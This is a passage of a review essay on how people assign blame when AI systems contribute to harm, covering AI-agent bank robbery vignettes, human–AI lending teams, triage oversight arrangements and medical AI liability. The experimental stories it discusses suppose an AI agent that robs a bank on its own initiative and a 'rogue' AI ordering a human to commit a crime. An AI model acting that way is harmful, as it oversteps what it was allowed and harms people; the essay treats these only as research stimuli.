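Experiments on other AI failures show that the choice of scale affects the results. In a 2024 study of cases such as racist automatic photo tags, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI more if they thought it had a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a news summary of the research, the company then got less blame when participants had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party independently.

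Adding the developer to the story did change how likely participants thought the losses would have been if Brown had not ordered the robbery. They put the likelihood at 24 without the developer and 59 with the developer, presumably because someone else could have used such a dangerous system to rob a bank. Yet Brown's cause and blame ratings did not change. Participants thus held him fully to blame for an outcome they thought would probably have happened anyway, much as Jones seems responsible in Frankfurt's example although Black would have made him act.

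Judgements of foreseeability also differed from judgements of blame. At low autonomy, participants thought the developer could foresee the losses better than Brown could, but they blamed Brown more. The developer may have known in general that its system could attack banks, while Brown intended this particular attack. Participants gave a developer that had skipped proper testing 62 for foreseeability, 19 points less than one that had tested and ignored the results. They blamed the two developers about equally, which fits the ordinary standard of negligence.

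### Splitting the AI in two

Many AI agents consist of a language model, which interprets the instruction and plans the steps, and software tools that carry them out. In the fifth study, with 160 participants, the story described these parts separately. The language model worked out how to rob the bank and directed the tool, which stole the passwords and moved the money.

At medium autonomy, participants rated the tool, which acted, somewhat higher for cause and blame than the language model, which planned, just as they had rated Ben higher than Adam. The tool got 78 for cause and 79 for blame, and the language model got 69 and 70. These differences were only just significant, and at low autonomy there was no clear difference between the two parts.

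When Brown had asked only for money, splitting the AI into components lowered his ratings more than adding the developer did. He was rated 25 for cause and 28 for blame, each about 17 points lower than in the first study. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over the extra components, leaving less for the human. But when Brown had ordered the robbery, his ratings did not fall, staying at 89 for cause and 93 for blame. If people simply divided responsibility among more parties, those ratings should have fallen too.

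The path model of blame explains this difference better. If Brown meant to rob the bank, the number of components in the software doesn't affect his reasons. But if he didn't mean to, a story in which a plan passes from one piece of software to another may make it seem harder for him to have known what was going on and prevented it. Consistent with this, his foreseeability rating fell to 18 from 38 in the first study.

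Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69. They describe the divided AI's score as an average of its two parts, but 69 is the language model's score alone. The tool scored 78, nearly the same as the undivided AI, so there is little evidence that people saw the AI as a whole as less of a cause.

### Does autonomy explain the ratings?

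Carro and Lagnado explain most of these results by perceived autonomy, an explanation that also appears in research on work teams. People see an AI that carries out an order as a mechanism that passes on the user's choice, so they trace the harm back to the user. An AI that chooses its own means interrupts that connection. Carro and Lagnado relate this to Alicke's culpable control model, in which blame depends on an agent's personal control over the harm.

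Some of the evidence fits the idea that autonomy affects blame. The AI did the same hacking at low and medium autonomy, yet participants' blame of it rose from 47 to 74. In the first study, 20% of participants' written explanations mentioned autonomy. But 26% mentioned intention or foreseeability and 18% mentioned breaking a norm, and these also varied along with autonomy across the stories. At low autonomy, Brown intends a crime, and the text even calls him "a malicious user". That alone would explain why people blamed him so much, even if the AI's autonomy made no difference to them.

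The increase in blame for the AI is better evidence, but it may partly depend on wording. The medium-autonomy story describes how the AI "figured out on its own" what to do and took the initiative. Petersen and Almor (2025) found that describing an AI as the one who acts can itself affect how people assign responsibility (*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*).

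Two results fit the explanation poorly. First, if people respond to how much autonomy an AI has, its ratings should have risen again when it chose its own goal, but they didn't. The effect looks more like a threshold, crossed when the AI rather than the user decides to commit the crime. Second, in the role swap, the AI that ordered Brown to rob the bank was described as "rogue" and wanted money for its own political campaign. Nobody was directing it, but its blame rating was 57, compared with 87 for a human in the same role.

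Carro and Lagnado could reply that participants don't believe an AI is autonomous just because a story describes it that way. They suggest that people may assume somebody remains in charge of any AI system. That could be right, but participants never rated how free they thought the AI was or how much control they thought Brown had, so low blame for a supposedly independent AI could mean that people doubted its independence or that they are reluctant to blame machines at all.

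Two changes to the story would help separate these possibilities. The low-autonomy version could vary whether the AI can refuse criminal orders. The medium-autonomy version could vary whether Brown sees the AI's plan in time to cancel it or learns of it only afterwards. If autonomy matters, the AI should get more blame when it could have refused, even though Brown's order is the same. If control matters, Brown should get more blame when he could have cancelled the plan. Participants would also need to rate autonomy and control, to check that they understood the story as intended.

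### Beyond the bank robbery

All five studies used the same bank robbery, while Meier and colleagues used cases from driving, medicine and the military. In their first two studies, breaking a norm raised blame equally for humans and machines. They conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

This seems to contradict the role swap, in which the human got more blame for every act. But a norm violation can raise blame by the same amount for humans and AI systems even if one starts from a lower level. Carro and Lagnado's figures roughly fit this pattern. Ordering a robbery instead of asking only for money raised a human instructor's blame by 37 points (from 50 to 87) and an AI instructor's by 31 (from 26 to 57). People may therefore respond to wrongdoing by humans and AI systems in much the same way while giving AI systems less blame overall.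 The lower starting level still conflicts with Meier and colleagues' finding that blame depended on the norm violation and not on who committed it. In their study, though, the agents acted side by side and neither took instructions from the other.

Meier and colleagues found a trade-off in blame between the two agents, and something similar appeared in the bank story, even though participants rated Brown and the AI separately. Carro and Lagnado's published figures imply that, for both cause and blame, Brown's ratings and the AI's had correlations of roughly −.25 to −.4 when the AI had chosen the robbery, and about zero when Brown had ordered it. Participants apparently chose between blaming Brown and blaming the AI when it was debatable whose fault the robbery was, but saw no need to excuse the AI in order to condemn a user who had ordered a crime. Foreseeability ratings showed no clear trade-off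 in any version, which makes sense because one party's knowledge doesn't reduce the other's.

The human got more blame than the AI in the role swap, but this does not hold in every setting. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, asked 298 people the same four questions about a patient who self-harms after talking to an AI or human therapist. Ratings of cause and blame did not differ between the two therapists, although participants thought the human could better foresee the harm when the therapist had shown little or moderate empathy. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes in car crashes. Gómez-Sánchez, Gordo and colleagues (2023), in *Who is to blame?*, found that people held humans more responsible than AI systems for air crashes, but only when the crash depended less on the error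 in question.

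## Loan decisions: is a human blamed more with an AI teammate?

In the bank robbery stories, it was clear who chose the crime and who carried it out. When a person and an AI system share a job, it is often unclear which of them made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of this situation, with 1,801 participants. The human member of a lending team got a larger share of the responsibility when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second human. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people shift responsibility onto a human who works with an AI. But the human's share would also be larger if people held the human no more responsible than usual and held the AI less responsible than a human colleague.

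### One slider for two teammates

In every story, a team of two at a bank checks loan applications against documents such as payslips and decides how much to lend. One member is an employee, and the other is either an AI system or a second employee. The bank later finds the team responsible for an error, but participants can't tell which member made it. Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone called Jo or "Employee 1".

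Participants answered on a divided scale, a slider with one team member at each end. In Study 1, they used one slider to rate who was more responsible. In the other studies, the score was the average of three sliders: whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. The table shows the employee's share out of 100.

| Study and error | Person judged | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Difference |
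|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 |
| 2: falsified client information | Employee 1 | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Employee 1 | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Jo | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |

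The paper gives the figure for the falsified information as 64.59 in its text, which the table above uses, but as 65.59 in its overview of the studies. The higher figure would make the difference 14.17 points. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because only 64.59 produces the average difference of 12.15 points that the paper reports for Study 2.

In Study 1, participants with an AI teammate took 47.81 of the 100 responsibility points themselves and gave the AI about 52, which is too close to an even split to say which they held more responsible. With a human colleague, they took only 40.81, so the AI made them less inclined to favour themselves but didn't lead them to take most of the responsibility. In the other three studies, the human's share next to an AI was clearly above half, at 56 to 65 points.

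Nyilasy and colleagues also say that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's tendency to excuse themselves. But in Study 4, participants were still lenient with themselves, by about the same amount in both kinds of team. They rated themselves 8 points lower than Jo when the teammate was an AI, and 10 points lower when it was a human. This suggests that the two effects are additive.

Participants disagreed much more when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. In the falsification story, the standard deviation was 22.7 points with an AI and 10.8 with a human. With two humans, most people apparently left the slider near the middle, as you'd expect if they had no idea who made the error. With an AI, an average of 65 may combine answers from people who gave the employee nearly all the responsibility and people who split it evenly.

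### More for the employee or less for the AI?

As with the benefits clerk, the employee's share of the blame can change even if people judge her the same. If a participant thinks that she and a human colleague each deserve 60 out of 100 for blame, but an AI deserves only 40, her share is 50% with the colleague and 60% with the AI. The difference in the lending studies is about that large.

Awad and colleagues had people separately rate a human and a machine driver who shared a car and both failed, and the ratings fit this explanation. People blamed the machine less without blaming the human more. On a scale that divides blame between the two, this would have raised the human's share by 6 to 9 points, close to the lending results. The best guess is therefore that much of the lending effect comes from people assigning less blame to the AI, but only separate ratings in the lending story could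 confirm it. The distinction would matter to a real employee, because a manager deciding whether to discipline her needs to know how badly she did, and her share of the blame compared with software is a poor guide to that.

For the same reason, the slider can't show whether people cared how serious the error was. Nyilasy and colleagues found almost identical shares for falsified financial information and for misnumbered files, and concluded that the effect holds for both serious and minor harm. This is right about how people split the responsibility, but participants may have thought both team members far more responsible for the falsification and still given the same shares.

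Averaging the three sliders also combines different judgements. The slider about whom the outcome depended on measures causal responsibility, the one about who should be punished measures accountability, and none of the three used the word "blame". A bank can dismiss an employee but can hardly punish software, so a participant might push the punishment slider all the way to the employee without thinking her more at fault. A 30-point shift on that slider alone would raise the average by 10 points. Study 1 had no punishment slider and found the smallest effect, 7 points, compared with about 10 for the same discrimination story in Study 4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to look at the three answers separately.

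### How much of the effect runs through autonomy

Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people see an AI as less free than a human colleague. An AI works within instructions, safeguards and a narrow role, so people assume the human was the one exercising judgement. In Study 2, participants used six more sliders to say which team member could have had more freedom, independence, say in managing the tasks, and so on. Employee 1's share of this perceived autonomy was about 53 with a human teammate and 71 with an AI teammate.

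The researchers used mediation analysis to find out how much of the effect on responsibility could be explained by perceived autonomy. A mediator carries an effect from a cause to an outcome. Here the cause is the type of teammate, the outcome is the employee's share of responsibility, and the proposed mediator is perceived autonomy.

1. Measure how much the AI teammate changes the mediator. It raised Employee 1's share of autonomy by 17.62 points.
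2. Measure how the mediator relates to the outcome among people who read about the same type of team. Each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.30 extra points of responsibility.
3. Multiply the two. The result, 5.33 points before rounding, is the indirect effect, the part that runs through autonomy.
4. Subtract it from the total effect of 12.15 points. The remaining 6.82 points are the direct effect, which the autonomy ratings leave unexplained.

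Perceived autonomy therefore accounts for 44% of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 3.06 to 7.88 points, which is between a quarter and almost two-thirds of the total effect.

The result doesn't prove that perceived autonomy causes people to hold the employee more responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues assigned the teammate at random, so the AI did cause the change in autonomy ratings in step 1. But they didn't randomize how autonomous participants thought the employee was, so the 0.30 in step 2 is only a correlation and could have other causes. Someone who believes that people should always answer for their machines may move both kinds of slider towards the employee. The format may also add to the correlation, because both ratings used sliders with the same two names at the ends, and some people drag a slider all the way while others leave it near the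 middle.

Judgements of responsibility could also have influenced ratings of autonomy, since participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility. Some may have decided that the employee was responsible and then rated her autonomy higher to justify that decision, as in Alicke's blame validation. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a reversed model, with responsibility as the mediator and autonomy as the outcome, would also give a statistically significant result, with about 2.7 points of the 17.6-point effect on autonomy mediated by responsibility. The data fit either order, so any reason to prefer one must come from other evidence or from theory.

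Study 3 tested whether people take responsibility because an AI colleague threatens their self-worth. Participants did not feel significantly more threatened by the AI than by a human, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. Based on the confidence interval, this explanation accounts for at most about a quarter of a point out of 10.36. It could still be true of people whose jobs really are at risk, since the participants only imagined working at the bank.

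### The opposite result with everyday AI systems

Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, report what looks like the opposite result. Their 321 participants judged the outcomes of everyday decisions that a human and an AI system had made together, and overall they tended to give more responsibility to the AI system. The researchers varied whether the outcome was good or bad and whether participants took the human's role or watched from outside.

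Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who has an AI teammate with a human who has a human teammate, while Brailsford and colleagues compared the AI with the human beside it. Both results can hold, because an employee's share can rise when an AI replaces her colleague and still be smaller than the AI's. The averages in the first lending study fit this pattern. The employee got 41 points next to a human and 48 next to an AI, and the AI got 52. In the other three lending studies the human got more than half, which does conflict with Brailsford and colleagues' finding.

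The tasks may explain this. Checking loan applications is the bank employee's job, and the stories stress that the error fell within the team's scope of work, so she has practical responsibility whatever her teammate does. Someone who makes an everyday decision with an AI system usually has no duty to check its output carefully. The fire station staff who named the ambulance crew as responsible for a self-driving ambulance also seemed to judge by the duties of the job.

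Another difference is that every lending story ends badly, while Brailsford and colleagues included good outcomes. In Longin and colleagues' study of driving assistants, participants gave the AI far more responsibility when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. If people judge everyday AI systems in the same way, the good outcomes would raise the AI's overall responsibility figure. A fair comparison with the lending stories would use only the bad outcomes.

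A third possibility is that people have different ideas of what the AI contributed. The lending stories don't describe how the two teammates worked together, so participants had to imagine it. When Carro and Lagnado varied this, participants blamed the AI more than its user if it had chosen the means, and less if it had followed an order. People may see everyday AI systems as making the choice, for example when a person simply accepts a recommendation.

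The response scale is a less likely explanation. A divided scale can exaggerate a change in someone's share, but a participant who holds the AI more responsible than the human can say so on either kind of scale. Whether participants judged themselves or Jo doesn't seem to explain the conflict either, since the lending effect was nearly the same for oneself (10.34 points) and for Jo (9.02). However, Dong and Bocian, whose 2024 experiments Nyilasy and colleagues cite, found that people attributed moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

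### Perceived mind as the rival explanation

People may also hold an AI less responsible because they think it has less of a mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds usually distinguish agency, the capacity to plan, exercise self-control and act on purpose, from experience, the capacity to feel. Autonomy in Nyilasy and colleagues' sense depends more on a team member's position than on their mind. A program that approves loans overnight with nobody checking has plenty of autonomy, even if it feels nothing, while a trainee who has to follow every instruction has little.

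*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on perceived mind. In its first study, 180 people read about AI failures based on real incidents and divided 100 points among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They gave the AI only about 8 points on average. Participants gave it 3.8 more for each extra point they rated its mind on a 7-point scale, and the AI's perceived experience was a stronger predictor than its perceived agency.

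That study was correlational, so the next one varied the description of the AI. Some participants read that the AI which had ranked medical staff for vaccination was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee, hiking and *Star Wars* and has a dog. Others read about an unnamed program. Participants rated how much each party was at fault on separate 7-point scales, giving Tay 3.03 and the unnamed program 2.36. They rated the programmer and the company around 6 in both versions. Giving the AI a personality raised its blame somewhat but didn't significantly reduce anyone else's.

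In a third study with 101 people, an AI that had shown violent videos to a child got 10 points out of 100 when it had a human name and personality, and 6 when it didn't. This evidence is weaker because the difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. Participants also read that the AI "can make intentional decisions". Those who believed this may have blamed the AI more because it seemed free to choose, which is close to the autonomy explanation.

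Research on robots suggests that perceived agency in particular affects blame. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, wrote 24 short stories about accidents and varied only whether the device that caused the injury was called an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In their first study, 145 people attributed 0.27 points more agency to the robots on a 7-point scale and blamed them 0.29 points more. In the second study, the label again affected perceived agency and blame, but not perceived experience. Experience therefore cannot explain why people blamed the robots more, although it was the stronger predictor in Joo's work.

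Dawtry and Callan also ran a mediation analysis and did not test the reversed model, in which people see more agency in a robot because they blame it. They considered that order unlikely because earlier research shows that perceived mental states affect blame. Their third study is better evidence that perceived agency affects blame, because it changed the robot's abilities directly. People attributed more agency and more blame to a sophisticated military robot involved in a civilian's death than to a simpler one. Neither the label in the first study nor the robot's abilities in the third changed how much people blamed the humans in charge of safety. People rated the robot and the humans separately, and the results again suggest that they can blame a machine more or less without changing how much they blame the humans around it.

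Agency in this sense lies somewhere between mind and autonomy. Dawtry and Callan's statements included that the robot can exert self-control and that it can influence the outcome of situations. The same result could therefore support either explanation, depending on which statement one considers. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) separates mind and autonomy more clearly. It found that people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI systems and robots than to supervised ones, although they largely thought that none of them were aware of what they did. Autonomy can apparently matter even when people see little awareness, but the paper's mediation analysis also suggested that seeing more awareness could change these judgements.

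### Why the lending studies don't rule out mind

Study 4 tested perceived mind in the lending story by asking participants to rate how capable the teammate was of telling right from wrong, understanding how others feel, remembering things and making plans. The AI averaged 3.6 out of 7 and the human colleague 4.6 to 5.0. If this difference explained the effect, participants who saw more mind in the teammate should have given the employee less responsibility. They gave her slightly more (1.05 points per point of mind), but this relationship was not statistically significant. Based on the confidence intervals, perceived mind could account for at most 0.9 points of the effect. If the relationship had been as strong as in Joo's first study, it would have accounted for roughly 4 or 5 points.

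On these figures, perceived mind as the study measured it explains almost nothing, but the measure is open to doubt. The human colleague scored no more than 5 out of 7, even though a bank employee obviously has a mind. Participants had just read that the team had treated clients unfairly, so they may have been judging the colleague's character when they rated whether the colleague could tell right from wrong. The four questions also didn't cover whether the teammate can feel anything, which was part of the stronger predictor in Joo's first study.

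Autonomy and mind weren't tested in the same way either. Participants compared the two team members' autonomy on sliders just like those for responsibility, but they rated mind only for the teammate, on a 7-point scale. The matching format could have strengthened the link between autonomy and responsibility. The two measures also come from different studies with different participants, so no analysis has compared them directly. Nyilasy and colleagues found that autonomy passed a mediation test and mind failed one, but this doesn't show that people care about autonomy and disregard mind.

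### How to tell the explanations apart

A better experiment would change autonomy and mind directly. In half of the stories the AI teammate would have to apply a fixed rulebook from head office, and in the other half it could set its own lending criteria. The employee would see the same documents and have the same power to reject a loan in every story. Keeping these the same matters because a rule requiring her approval for every loan, for example, would reduce the AI's freedom and increase her control at the same time.

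To test whether autonomy explains the effect, the stories would need human teammates with the same two levels of freedom. If it does, the employee should get as much responsibility next to a human who must follow the rulebook as next to an AI that must. If she still gets ten points more next to the AI, something other than autonomy must explain the difference. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that the effect could reverse when an AI has broad authority or the human has to follow strict procedures.

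Some versions could give the AI a personality and feelings, as Joo did with Tay, to change how much mind people perceive in it, without mentioning what it is allowed to decide. If perceived mind matters, people should hold this AI more responsible even though its powers are the same. Perceived mind and autonomy may be hard to change separately, because people may infer a mind from free behaviour. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) offers a way to check. Its first experiment varied the autonomy of an imaginary assistant, Corion, and measured perceived autonomy and perceived mind on sliders from 0 to 100, but didn't ask about blame. In the bank experiment, a separate group of participants should rate autonomy and mind, so that judgements of responsibility can't influence the ratings.

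Everyone else would rate the employee and the teammate separately, answering different questions about cause, blame and punishment. This would show whether people think worse of the employee or only think better of the AI, and whether the effect depends on software being hard to punish.

The story should also say whose job it was to check the payslips. Participants in the lending studies may have assumed that a human who works with an AI is there to check its output, while two human colleagues divide the work evenly. The employee would then have a duty to check the AI's work but not a colleague's. If the difference in blame disappeared once the story assigned the checking to one of the two, we wouldn't need autonomy or mind to explain it.

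## Hospital triage: does a human in the loop take the blame?

The lending stories didn't say whose job it was to check the payslips, but in a hospital each person's job is usually clear. A triage nurse decides which emergency patients need a doctor first, and a hospital that buys an AI system to sort patients has to decide how much say the nurse keeps. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for emergency triage as high-risk and requires human oversight, though the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

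*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments on how the nurse's role affects judgements of moral responsibility. The researchers mention further scenarios, with 3,700 participants in total, but no full paper seems to have appeared.

### Approving, supervising or standing aside

In both experiments, a triage system called Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it. The 260 participants in the first experiment each read about one of three arrangements.

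- Human in the loop: Astra's decisions take effect only if the nurse approves them.
- Human on the loop: Astra acts by itself, and the nurse steps in only when necessary.
- Human out of the loop: the nurse has no part in the decisions once the system is running.

Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the loop and on the loop, but far less responsible out of the loop, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed then, by more than 0.73 standard deviations, presumably upwards because no nurse stood between their system and the patient. Astra's rating was effectively the same in all three arrangements.

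The researchers conclude that laypeople are largely insensitive to the distinction between approving and supervising, which scholars and regulators take very seriously. With about 87 people per arrangement, a difference of up to 0.3 standard deviations between the two could have gone undetected in the first experiment. But the second experiment, twice as large, found the same general pattern, so any difference is probably small compared with the effect of removing the nurse.

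People may have a good reason for treating the two roles alike. In the path model, blame for an unintentional harm depends on whether a person had the duty and the power to prevent it. A nurse who supervises Astra has both, as does a nurse who approves each decision. Similarly, Awad and colleagues found that a human who only monitored an automated car got almost as much blame as one who drove.

The sentencing study seems to show the opposite, since participants held a reviewer less responsible for a recommendation when an AI had written it, even though the reviewer could reject it. But in that study, the AI also replaced the reviewer as the recommendation's author. In the triage story, Astra makes the classification in every version, so the nurse is never its author.

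Astra's steady rating is harder to explain. Earlier research found that people assign more responsibility to autonomous AI systems than to supervised ones, and Astra has more autonomy when it works unsupervised than when it needs approval for everything. Perhaps participants cared more about what Astra did, which was the same each time, than about how closely it was supervised. In the bank robbery stories, people blamed the AI more when it chose the crime on its own, and Astra never makes that kind of choice.

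### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop isn't enough to give a person control. Someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on is in the loop but has too little information and too few options to influence much.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that people control an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic fails the first requirement if he sees someone in trouble on the street and knows he should help, but can't bring himself to go outside. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second requirement, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions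 for automated systems, tracking and tracing, which are both necessary for what they call meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds reliably to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons, including in situations that haven't come up yet. They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A triage system could go wrong in the same way if it learned to classify patients as urgent because they arrived by ambulance. It would be right about most of them, but it would send a man who walks in with a heart attack to the back of the queue.

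Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately blame them for those effects. The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the IT staff know that Astra is unreliable for patients who walk in, but think the hospital alone is responsible for catching its mistakes. The board accepts that it will be blamed for Astra's mistakes, but expects hardly any. Nobody then meets the whole condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would see a responsibility gap. Their own example involves programmers and military commanders.

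*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an objection to relying on tracking alone, which is that some moral reasons apply to everybody. The nurse, the IT staff and the board all have reason to want the sickest patients treated first, so a system that responds to this reason responds to all of them equally. Tracking therefore can't identify who is responsible when something goes wrong, and tracing is needed for that.

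In the second triage experiment, 520 participants read stories that combined the three loop arrangements with a system that either satisfied or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system violated the conditions, but their ratings of the nurse and Astra were almost unchanged. The researchers call the increases pronounced. Converted from the published figures, they are about 0.3 standard deviations for the IT staff and 0.4 for the board, which is modest next to the effect of taking the nurse out of the loop.

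Participants held the people at the top more responsible without holding the nurse any less responsible. The abstract describes this as blame shifting up the decision-making chain, but "shift" is the wrong word if nobody's rating fell.

Participants responded to the violations by holding two groups of humans more responsible, not by excusing everyone, although in theory the violations could have opened a responsibility gap. They may have thought it careless to install a system nobody properly understands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is compatible with this. They compare tracing to the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

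Because the stories changed tracking and tracing together, we can't tell which of them mattered. If the stories presented the violations as failures by the IT staff and the board, the nurse's rating may have stayed the same because participants had no new reason to think better or worse of the nurse.

### Is the nurse a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

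One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage focused on them and neglected the control room's designers and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

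Elish draws her evidence from case histories and press coverage. These show that people can blame operators in this way, but not how often they do.

Some of the triage results fit her crumple zone idea. Participants held the nurse no less responsible when the system violated tracking and tracing, even though they held the nurse's superiors more responsible. But the nurse's rating fell steeply when the nurse had no part in the decision, so people clearly don't blame whichever human is closest. Participants also held the IT staff and the board more responsible for a badly controlled system, so the crumple zone didn't protect the people behind the technology very well.

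The experiments can't show whether the nurse got too much blame, because the researchers report no measure of whether the nurse could have prevented the death. A high blame rating is fair for a nurse who saw the patient struggling for breath and still approved a low priority, because that nurse had plenty of control. A nurse with forty patients waiting and only a coloured label on a screen is also in the loop but has very little control, so the same rating would make that nurse a crumple zone.

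The closest thing to a proper test is Beckers and colleagues' study of partially automated cars, in which people blamed drivers even though they knew the drivers had become less able to avoid a crash. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, calls this mismatch between blame and ability a "culpability gap".

Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) found a closer connection between blame and ability. Participants classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous with the help of an AI app, then read about someone who was poisoned after the app made a mistake. How much they blamed each party depended on how far they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the poisoning.

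An operator can become a crumple zone in two ways. People may know that the operator could do little and blame the operator anyway, as they did with the drivers. Or they may overestimate what the operator could do, which is closer to the mismatch between actual and perceived control that Elish describes at Three Mile Island. A hospital could protect a nurse in the second case by explaining what the nurse could see and how much time there was, but the explanation wouldn't help much in the first. Asking participants how much control they thought the nurse had would show which was happening.

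Measuring the nurse's actual control would need a different method. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) developed one. A human–AI team performs triage in a simulated pandemic, and researchers assess three components of control, which they call subjective, normative and moral.

### Biased decisions with and without AI advice

Neither triage experiment included a hospital without AI, so we don't know whether the nurse would have got more or less blame for making the same mistake alone. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes a study that compared decisions made with and without AI. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare that appeared racially biased. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, although they expected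 algorithms to be less accurate in these fields.

The reduction left the human about as responsible as when another human had given the advice, so the effect does not seem specific to AI. The summary gives no sample sizes or averages, so it is hard to tell how large the reduction was or how precise the comparison is. It also treats accountability, responsibility and moral culpability as roughly the same, although a judge who follows a biased recommendation might seem less blameworthy but still be just as accountable.

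The lending studies left open whether people think worse of the employee or only better of the AI. In the MIT study, participants held the human about equally responsible whether the adviser was a person or a machine. If this result holds up, it suggests that people don't think worse of a human just because the other party is a machine.

The MIT result is compatible with Elish's argument, because a decision-maker can get less blame with an AI than without one and still get more than their actual control justifies.

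### Doctors who follow or reject the advice

A human in the loop can also disagree with the AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians judge a doctor whose patient is harmed by chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. Laypeople imagined being jurors in a malpractice case, while physicians imagined being medical experts in one, and both groups rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

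The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received. Higher ratings mean the decision seemed more reasonable, which should make the doctor less likely to be found liable.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
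| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' highest rating, but the scale ends at 7 and the reported differences between groups fit 6.07.)

Americans rated doctors 0.42 points more favorably when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave, and another 0.29 points more favorably when they gave the standard dose. German laypeople put more weight on the standard dose, and the AI's agreement barely improved their ratings of a doctor who departed from that dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups reward doctors both for following the AI and for following standard care. This is less certain for the physicians, a much smaller group. Standard care had no statistically significant effect of its own on their ratings, which may reflect the AI's agreement alone.

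The doctor had the final say in every version, so these differences can't come from differences in control. Advice seems to serve as evidence of whether the decision was sensible. Participants were asked about reasonableness, which is central to legal liability, but they weren't asked how much they blamed the doctor. Tacconelli and colleagues collected the data in 2023 and 2024, and people may take an AI's disagreement more seriously now.

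Research on radiologists has produced similar findings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because a radiologist has some reason to disregard a system that often raises false alarms. Penn State reports on a later study in which mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed, and the way the hospital had built AI into the radiologist's workflow affected their view of the radiologist's liability.

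Whether AI raises or lowers a human's responsibility may therefore depend mostly on whether the human agreed with it. If a patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed the AI's advice has some protection from blame, while one who rejected it is more exposed. This gives clinicians an incentive to defer to the AI, even where the hospital keeps them in the loop to catch the AI's mistakes.

### How clinicians judge one another

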